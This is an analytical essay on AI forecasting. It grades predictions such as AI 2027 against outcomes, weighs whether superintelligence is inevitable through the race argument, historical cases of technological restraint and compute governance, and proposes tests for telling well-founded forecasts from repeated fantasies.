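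### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), later graded its many numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the story, so a year's worth of predicted progress would take about eighteen and a half months. In July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75%, or sixteen months.

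The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the story, the best score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it actually reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue rate was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. For September 2026, Todd put Anthropic's revenue rate at around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the story.

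People usually exaggerate when they mark their own work, but Lifland and Kokotajlo published their calculations and used the less flattering of two averages. The other average would have put the pace at 75% to 84% in February. Some shortfall was also to be expected because, as Todd points out, the story showed what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast.

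The forecasters have since revised their dates twice, first later and then earlier. In April 2025, they gave 2028 as a rough median for AI that could do all the coding at a leading company. By early 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s. In April 2026, after several models did better than the forecasters had expected, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's date had moved earlier, to mid-2028. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus had also become more cautious just before progress surprised them. Their median date for AGI was 2033 in February 2026, up from 2031 a year earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

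Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went from being too bold to being too cautious in about a year and a half. The largest revision came in November, after METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that if METR was right, AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%.

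### Radiologists, code and agents

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to revive neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. Hinton's advice was therefore bad, and the advice was what mattered to medical students choosing a career. The job figures are a weaker test of his claim about accuracy, because software could read some scans better than a doctor without replacing one.

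Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* calls this mostly false, but says the unevenness of AI's abilities makes it hard to judge. The prediction is hard to judge only if "smarter" means better at some things. In October 2025 the best agent matched a professional on only one freelance project in forty, so AI was far from being smarter than any human across the board.

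Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The deadline passed that September, and both collections count his prediction as a miss. It looks less foolish now, because AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders promise in six months tends to take six to eighteen. But "most" could be less than 90%, and Google DeepMind is only one company.

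Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 is harder to judge. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that general-purpose agents, which can book a trip or fill in a form, struggled to attract users that year. But they also quote Anthropic's report that its coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September. Whether agents had "joined the workforce" depends on whether a tool that programmers supervise counts as a worker. If Altman meant agents that employers could hire in place of people, he was wrong.

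Only one of the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger came true. It was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance. *2025 in AI predictions* also found that most of the predictions it checked had overestimated AI.

These results seem to contradict Todd's partly because the two kinds of collection sample different people. A survey includes everyone who takes part, even people with nothing striking to say, while AI Forecast Ledger sets out to record the loudest predictions, which have the same bias towards early dates as the older public forecasts of AGI. The survey questions were also mostly about test scores and revenue, whereas the company leaders talked about machines doing people's jobs, which has taken longer. A reader can therefore expect a leader's date for replacing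 workers to be too early and a survey's date for a benchmark score to be too late.

### The sceptics' record

Unlike most sceptics, Gary Marcus makes predictions that other people can check. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up a list of tasks, and Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges that he was right, and that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, a test of reading comprehension. He did much worse on mathematics. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon reach the top level in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

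Rodney Brooks, who disputed Sutton's bitter lesson, has kept a longer record. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since. Many of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so each year without the event counts in its favour. These predictions are a good check on enthusiasts' deadlines, but a weaker test of whether Brooks knows when the technology will arrive. Much of his list also concerns machines that move around in the physical world, where progress has been slower than in mathematics or programming.

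In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls attending a conference in 2015 and dismissing its talk of dangerous AI, in an article, as a distraction from helping the poor. He had assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for the technology if it were going to matter. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had believed, and he gives more weight to the people he once dismissed.

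As evidence, Matthews cites Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's accurate forecasts for 2025. According to Epoch AI, they came third and fourteenth of the 421 people in the survey. That is good evidence of skill at predicting the next year, although some people near the top of any large contest are lucky. Matthews has also come to agree with his employer, a grant-maker that has long taken the risks of AI seriously. But he gains nothing from admitting that his best-known article on the subject was mistaken.

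Most sceptics make no forecasts that can be checked. Newport, for example, writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, but gives no date or probability. Some enthusiasts' forecasts are also hard to check. The 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, which will make the prediction hard to mark. The report does mark its predictions each year, and of the previous ten it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

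### From test scores to superintelligence

The people who were best at predicting next year's scores disagree about the next fifty years. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other long-term disasters. Similarly, Epoch AI found that among the 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate in their predictions for 2025 as those who expected it later.

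Forecasters can agree on benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for AGI were far apart partly because Lifland trusted benchmarks much more than Erdil did as a measure of progress towards it. A score of 94% on FrontierMath is some evidence for both views until somebody shows what else the model can do.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both have made that forecast, so the economic data don't yet favor either date.

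None of the recent forecasts that have come due was about superintelligence itself, but the next one due, Musk's, is. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would arrive the next year "for sure". The deadline is 31 December 2026, and the best public models still can't match a professional on most freelance projects. If "for sure" means 100% and superintelligence doesn't arrive by then, Musk would get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Someone who had given it a 2% chance would score 0.0004, and would have almost no reason to change their mind about 2040.

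The end of 2027 will be a better test. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that by then, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is close to superintelligence and far more than LEAP's definition of AGI requires, yet the LEAP panel's answers in the spring implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If AI this capable does appear by the end of 2027, most of the panel's experts will have been wrong by decades. If it doesn't, a 50% forecast will score 0.25, an unremarkable result that wouldn't discredit the forecast.

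## Is inevitability a fact about the technology or a story told about it?

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for the end of 2027 applies only if companies don't deliberately slow down. People who call superintelligence inevitable drop that condition. Some justify this by arguing that rivals will build the technology whatever any one company or country decides. Their critics think the certainty came before the argument, from religion, ideology or commerce, and that it is better evidence about the believers than about machines.

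### Religion, myth and eugenics

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others borrow from Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. The books predict that people will copy their minds into machines, and that the machines will take over the cosmos and live for ever. Geraci's earlier article, also called *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), lists three features the religious visions share: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and a belief that people will live there in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil likewise treat the body as a limitation and look forward to a universe full of intelligence.

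In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci suggests that the parallels count against the predictions, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He adds that Kurzweil and Moravec point to real technological achievements, and this matters more than the resemblance. In 1944, a physicist who warned that one bomb could burn a whole city would have sounded like the Book of Revelation, but the likeness would have been no evidence of whether a chain reaction would work. The parallel is also much closer for Kurzweil, who expects to merge with the machines, than for a researcher who extrapolates METR's time-horizon trend by eighteen months.

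Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, looked for the belief in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to the mid-1970s, reading about a hundred articles from each closely. Writers often described machines in words borrowed from living things. A 1971 article, for example, said a Japanese robot had "real feeling" because it had a sense of touch. Writers also predicted that computers would soon do whatever they couldn't yet do. In 1964, one writer was sure that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of cities. Researchers wrote some of these articles themselves, so the claims didn't come only from journalists.

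The magazines also printed plenty of doubts, and Natale and Ballatore think the dispute helped keep the idea alive. *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023) compares AI to parapsychology, where believers and debunkers sustain a single endless debate. On their account, the myth survives failed predictions because they give both sides something new to argue about. If Ballatore and Natale are right, Newport's essay also helps keep the "fairy tale" in circulation.

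They define a technological myth by its influence and leave open whether it is true. That is a sensible rule for historians, but it means that their history can't show whether this myth is false, since a true but widely doubted belief could have spread in the same way. They nevertheless wrote in 2023 that hopes of reaching general, human-like AI were "still likely to be disappointed". They would need evidence about the machines to support that forecast.

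In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher charge. They argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the British and American eugenics movement, that the movement's prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps those people evade accountability. They urge researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, named after the pair's acronym for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism.

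All of this could be right without making AGI any less feasible. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which is still a sound method. The history is more relevant to what people should want. If the builders' idea of a better future excludes disabled people, for example, that is a good reason not to let the builders decide alone, and a stronger one if they are likely to succeed.

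### Who gains from the word

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan accuses the AI companies of manufacturing inevitability. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". In his account, executives announce that AGI is coming whether we like it or not. Investors then put in money because it seems near, researchers join the companies because the future is apparently being built there, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, finds the usual forecast of five to twenty years suspiciously convenient, because it is close enough to justify spending now but too distant for anyone to be held to the prediction soon.

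There is some evidence that talk of future machines draws attention away from present ones. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, describes Sam Altman's testimony to the US Congress that year. Altman proposed licences for powerful AI systems, but said they were "not for what these models are capable of today", and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies also covered only models more powerful than any then in use. O'Shaughnessy's doubts about the technology have held up poorly, but the point about attention doesn't depend on them.

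O'Sullivan goes further than the evidence when he calls the discourse a strategy for power. By his own account, the idea goes back to von Neumann in the 1950s and Good in the 1960s, long before companies sold chatbots, so commerce can explain why the belief spread but not how it began. Belief in superintelligence has also led some people to demand that the companies stop, which the companies don't want.

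He writes that the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief, rather than whether AGI is coming. But we could know who benefits and still not know whether we need to prepare for AGI.

### How much a motive should count

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. But a motive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

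Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of AGI by a certain date, and an executive who is raising money announces that it will arrive by then. If the executive would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the announcement should raise your estimate only to 22%, because you would probably have heard it either way. If the same announcement came from a researcher with nothing to sell, who would make it 60% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to 60%.

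This discount applies only to claims we have to take on trust. Anthropic had a lot to gain from the Riemann proof, but the programs that checked it would have accepted the same file from anyone. The discount applies partly to METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, because outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind it.

Sceptics have motives too. A columnist can win readers by criticising hype, a professor may not want a rival's method to succeed, and a lawyer may hope that no machine will ever do legal work. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who divided those who fear AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", by which he meant executives who would profit if regulation kept out competitors. Andreessen invests in companies that regulation could hold back. Each side can keep accusing the other of self-interest, but these accusations are not evidence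 about the machines.

When a company warns that its work could end in catastrophe but carries on building, its warning is fairly weak evidence. We usually believe people who speak against their own interests, as the company seems to be doing, but the warning can also benefit the company. O'Sullivan thinks it makes the builders look indispensable, and Andreessen thinks it could lead to rules that protect them from start-ups.

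A claim counts for more when the speaker gives something up to make it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 over fears about where AI was heading. That suggests he was sincere, but he was presumably also sincere in his advice about radiologists, which proved wrong. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton thinks AI optimists and pessimists differ mainly in temperament, and that he has attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

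### The race argument

Proponents don't always make it clear whether they have a reason for calling superintelligence inevitable. Fisher and Severini find that Mustafa Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself, and elsewhere explains it by demand, costs and companies' incentives. The second explanation is an argument whose premises people can test, while the first only says that technology advances because it is in its nature to advance.

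Vinge gave the classic statement of it in 1993: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, that a country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. In its modern form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

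- It is possible to build superintelligence.
- Whoever builds it first will gain a great advantage over their rivals.
- So each rival will try to build it, whatever the others do.
- Nobody can stop all of them.
- So somebody will build it.

Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, by an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, calls this kind of reasoning misleading and the latest form of technological determinism, the idea that technology sets its own course and society has to adapt. The label fits some enthusiasts but doesn't identify a false premise. The arguments that superintelligence is impossible are weak, so the first premise may well be true. The third and fourth premises are easier to attack.

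The third doesn't follow from the second if superintelligence is dangerous to whoever builds it. In an example with invented numbers, two countries each choose whether to try to build it. The first to succeed gains 10 and the other loses 5. If both try, each has an even chance of being first. Whoever builds it, there is also some chance of a disaster in which both countries each lose 100. The table gives one country's average result.

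| Chance of disaster | The country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −9.8 |
| 5% | Build | 4.5 | −2.6 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −24 |
| 20% | Build | −12 | −18 |

When the chance of disaster is 5%, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does. So both build, and they end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument assumes something like it. When the chance is 20%, building is better only if the rival is building too, so neither country has a reason to build if each can be sure that the other is holding back. With these numbers, the first situation gives way to the second at a risk of about 9%.

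Governments that were terrified of superintelligence might therefore still race to build it, but mainly because they couldn't trust one another. Inspections could solve that problem, but they wouldn't help if two governments disagreed about the danger. A government that put the risk at 5% would build anyway, and its more fearful rival would then have reason to build too.

### Technologies that people left alone

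Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, but no one is confirmed to have cloned a person. Scientists have also mostly refrained from germline editing, changing an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants would inherit. The main exception was the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

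AI Impacts has looked for technologies that people had a strong incentive to pursue but didn't. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases AI Impacts has investigated. Human genetic engineering appears only as a plausible case that AI Impacts hasn't studied.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
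| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards slowed research |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains that regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Social norms also matter. A drug company that had infected volunteers against the rules might not have survived the scandal.

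AI Impacts itself points out a weakness in these examples. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have. Any one company may have had far less to gain than the trillions in the table. Restraint can also break down quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

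*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, adds many more cases of restraint. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Nobody built the bomb Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. For centuries, nobody in England built mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas argues that we underestimate how common restraint is because people remember the weapons that armies used and mostly forget the ones that nobody built.

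He is probably right, but these cases weaken the race argument less than their number suggests. The argument is only that *somebody* will build superintelligence. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, but nine countries have them. Suppose ten countries or companies could build superintelligence, and each had a 2% chance a year of breaking a ban, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would break it within twenty years is 98%. With only two, it is 55%. England also got its sawmills eventually, so many of these examples are better evidence that people can delay a technology than that they can prevent it for good.

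AI is also harder to restrain than most of these technologies. Maas notes that restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, whereas language models already bring in billions. Better AI could also help armies with planning, espionage and weapons, while a cloned baby would be of no use to them. AI development is easier to disguise, too. AI Impacts observes that anyone can tell fairly early that a company is building a nuclear power station, but a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

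The most important difference may be how much harm a single breach could do. He Jiankui's experiment put a few children at risk, and the norm against germline editing survived it. If one superintelligence could endanger everyone, a ban as effective as the rules on nuclear power still wouldn't be enough.

### Could anyone stop it?

Whether governments could stop every rival depends largely on chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes what a ban would involve. Governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research aimed at getting round the limit, and let rival countries check their compliance. Barnett isn't a neutral observer, because he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute),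 which has long warned about superintelligence. But other people can check many of his claims, because they are about factories and data centres.

At present, physical constraints make AI development easier to control. A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and that many are hard to hide. But smugglers can move chips without leaving records, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

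Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model required 100,000 chips today, one chip could train it just as quickly after about ten and a half years at the slower rate, or less than three at the faster one. Running a finished model takes only a few chips, far fewer than training it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so no country could prove that it had deleted every copy.

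The claim that "nobody can stop all of them" might therefore be false now, if the United States and China were both determined to act, and could become true within a decade. Barnett considers some of the political obstacles reversible, such as the influence of AI companies or a country's refusal to allow inspections. He considers others difficult to reverse, such as society's dependence on AI. He considers progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

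Restraint that comes too early also has drawbacks. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Going slowly is valuable because it preserves the option of stopping if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Even so, the paper concludes in hindsight that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments" was premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Barnett's answer is to put the means of stopping in place now, at relatively small cost, without necessarily using them. This seems sensible if nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late to stop.

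### Attempts to choose

In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The companies have kept releasing stronger models, as they did after the 2023 letter. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposed terms for a treaty, including restrictions on research and a halt that might last decades. It acknowledges that the United States and China aren't worried enough to agree to such a treaty.

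The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced regular discussions on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control". Neither statement includes a commitment to limit training or allow inspections, which the race argument suggests would matter most.

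Nuclear history suggests how international control of AI could fail. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some researchers conclude from this that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. It also finds that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail.

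### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Predictions of superintelligence can help bring it about, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money. If investors believe the prediction, they pay for chips and researchers, which speeds up progress and makes the prediction more convincing. If a government believes that its rival will build superintelligence regardless, it has a reason to build first, and the rival can then point to that government's programme to justify its own. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

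O'Sullivan adds that money and talent flow towards the predicted future and away from the alternatives. Researchers who might have worked on AI that can explain its decisions join laboratories that build larger language models instead. So if superintelligence arrives in 2035 as predicted, that may be because the forecasters understood the technology well, or because they persuaded people to spend a trillion dollars on it.

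But belief isn't always enough to produce a technology. Japan's government believed in the Fifth Generation project and paid for it for ten years without getting intelligent computers. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Experts warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, so programmers spent the late 1990s repairing software, and few computers failed. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably hope their prediction will do the same.

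Because forecasts can influence what people do, readers need to know how the chance of superintelligence depends on those actions, and a single probability doesn't show this. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2040 if companies carry on as they are, and a 10% chance if the major governments agree on a limit by 2028 and enforce it. If the forecaster gives such an agreement a 20% chance, the overall forecast is 50% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%). That figure is enough for someone betting on the outcome, but a government deciding whether to negotiate needs the other two, because the gap between them is its best estimate of what an agreement would achieve.

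Anyone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable by 2040 should put both of those figures close to 100% and explain why even an enforced limit would fail. Vinge tried to do this in 1993, but he was writing about hardware in general, before the most powerful AI depended on a few chip factories. Most people who call superintelligence inevitable today seem to have only the first figure in mind, and "likely unless governments stop it" would be clearer.

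## What separates a well-founded forecast from a repeated fantasy?

A forecaster who says "likely unless governments stop it" has named a condition that other people can watch. That is one mark of a serious forecast, and researchers who study prediction have suggested several more. Armstrong and Sotala drew up tests for AI predictions when they analysed their collection of 95 dated ones. Two years later, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried a revised set on five well-known cases. Together with research on political and long-range forecasting, their work suggests seven questions to ask:

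- Does the forecaster name an observable outcome, a date and a probability?
- Does the forecaster explain how the outcome would come about?
- Has the forecaster made shorter-term predictions that could fail?
- Does the remaining work need known effort or unknown discoveries?
- Would the forecast survive small changes to history?
- Has the forecaster, or the method, beaten a simple baseline?
- Has the forecaster said what would change their mind?

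### An outcome, a date and a probability

In 1964, forecasters predicted that automation would progress to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asks what would count as such a machine. One that did well only on IQ tests might qualify, and so might one that beat people at chess. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to score. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was slightly too high.

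Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He learned little, largely because so many forecasters used vague wording or didn't say how confident they were. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies had ever checked how the forecasts turned out.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) describe a check on wording in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A clairvoyant who knew the whole future should be able to answer a forecasting question without asking what it means. The *State of AI Report*'s "AGI 2027" fails this check because it leaves AGI undefined. A prediction with several parts also needs a rule for grading it. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report* counts every part, not only the easiest.

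The probability matters because we can't judge forecasters only by how often they are right. A forecaster who is right half the time judged their own knowledge accurately if they were 50% sure each time, but was badly overconfident if they were 90% sure.

Probabilities for different dates also have to fit together. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within T years is:

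chance = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which adds up to 63% over a century. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate. A 3% chance of AGI each year implies a 26% chance within ten years, so someone who accepts the yearly figure can't also call AGI by 2036 a negligible possibility.

### Reasons and early signs

A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what causes it. Moore's law held for decades, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that people had not agreed on why. But when a forecaster explains the mechanism, other people can examine that explanation as well as the conclusion, including assumptions the forecaster may not have noticed.

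Armstrong and colleagues use the example of the philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem made AI impossible. Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the system can't prove. Lucas thought that people could see the truth of such statements and machines could not. Armstrong and colleagues found that his argument assumes, without stating it, that a real computer program would behave like a perfect logician that instantly knows everything it can prove, rather than like a fallible person. Someone who doubts Lucas's conclusion can argue about that assumption instead of about his reputation.

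Writing the reasons down can also improve the forecast. In many fields, a simple formula based on an expert's own criteria predicts better than the expert does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore put more trust in models than in judgement, and the most trust in models that break a problem into parts.

Shorter-term predictions give long-range forecasters some of the feedback they otherwise lack. Someone who predicts superintelligence in 2045 and says nothing about the years before can't be proved wrong until then. If they also predict what AI will do by 2030, readers can check their reasoning sooner. Success on the earlier prediction doesn't guarantee success on the later one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, warns that people can be well calibrated on clear short-term questions and still do badly on vague long-term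 ones. But a failed interim prediction is still a good reason to look for a fault in the forecaster's model.

### Effort and discovery

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that people know how to do, given enough time and money. Insight means finding an idea that nobody has had yet.

People are fairly good at predicting effort. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take, provided they aren't working on it themselves, and video games usually come out late but rarely by a huge margin. Predicting when somebody will have a new idea is much harder. Armstrong and Sotala observed that mathematicians seldom tried to say when anyone would settle questions such as the Riemann hypothesis or whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve).

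The arrival of AI seemed even harder to predict than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is at least a precise statement, because nobody could list the ideas that AI was missing. Yet many forecasters estimated the brain's computing power and worked out when computers would match it. That treats AI as a matter of effort alone, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that these forecasters often didn't show that no new idea was needed. They found the case convincing for very few plans, one of which was whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in detail and simulating the scan on a computer.

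The proof that Alpöge found with Claude in 2026 could mean that discovery becomes a matter of effort once there is enough computation, or only that the timing of discoveries is as hard to predict as Armstrong and Sotala said.

They were right that nobody could predict when the proof would come. That remained true for 167 years, and even two years before the proof appeared, AI researchers' median forecast for a result of this kind was about 28 years too late.

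If nobody can say when a discovery will come, the forecast should cover a wide range of dates, including early ones. People easily mistake uncertainty about the date for evidence that the discovery is far away.

Discoveries are also easier to predict in bulk than one at a time, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down but not which ones. OpenAI's unreleased model made progress on roughly one in eleven of the problems it received. A company with a figure like that could estimate how many results a similar model would get from a similar set of problems, though not which ones, and to that extent AI has made some mathematical discovery a matter of effort.

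How much this helps a forecast of superintelligence depends on how many discoveries are missing and whether any one of them would be enough. If ten possible discoveries each have an independent 5% chance of being made in any year, and any one would be enough, the chance of success in the first year is 40%. If all ten are necessary, the chance of making them all within ten years is about 1 in 9,000. If AI raised the yearly chance of each discovery from 5% to 20%, that chance would rise to 32%.

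Although real discoveries aren't independent and these numbers are invented, they show why a sceptic has to argue both that many key innovations are missing and that AI won't greatly speed up the search for them. A proponent has to show that success in mathematics carries over to AI research, where new ideas take longer to check. The distinction between effort and discovery therefore still holds after the Riemann proof, but it is a weaker argument for a long wait.

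### Other histories, simple rivals and second thoughts

Armstrong and colleagues propose testing forecasts based on historical patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, in ways the forecaster's model ignores, and asking whether the pattern would still have appeared. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, fitted a pattern to the dates of humanity's great transformations, including the rise of farming and industry, and used it to estimate when the next would come. But the industrial revolution might have come much later if Europe had had little coal. So either Hanson's pattern is partly an accident, or coal mattered much less than most historians think.

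Moore's law does better, because it is hard to think of a small change to the past fifty years that would have stopped chips from improving, as long as there was a market economy and no great catastrophe. METR's time-horizon trend probably falls somewhere in between. If ChatGPT had flopped in 2022, investors might have spent far less on AI, and the doubling time could have been longer. This doesn't refute the trend, but anyone who extends it is also assuming that investment will continue.

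A forecaster should also beat a simple method, such as assuming that the current trend will continue. In Tetlock's best-known study, experts made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. According to Cato Unbound, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple extrapolation. Tetlock and colleagues reject the common claim that this proves experts know no more than chimpanzees throwing darts, and their later results give some reason for hope.

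In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons within five, ten and twenty-five years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The nuclear specialists did better than the others, even on the twenty-five-year forecasts. Specialists had no advantage on a similar question about which national borders would change.

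Forecasting over decades is therefore possible for some questions. The study was small and the forecasters were in a hurry, so it is weak evidence about which ones. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly and have a known base rate, and AGI has neither advantage. The RAND review adds that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and that superforecasters know less about AI, and it finds no evidence for deciding whether forecasting skill or subject knowledge matters more.

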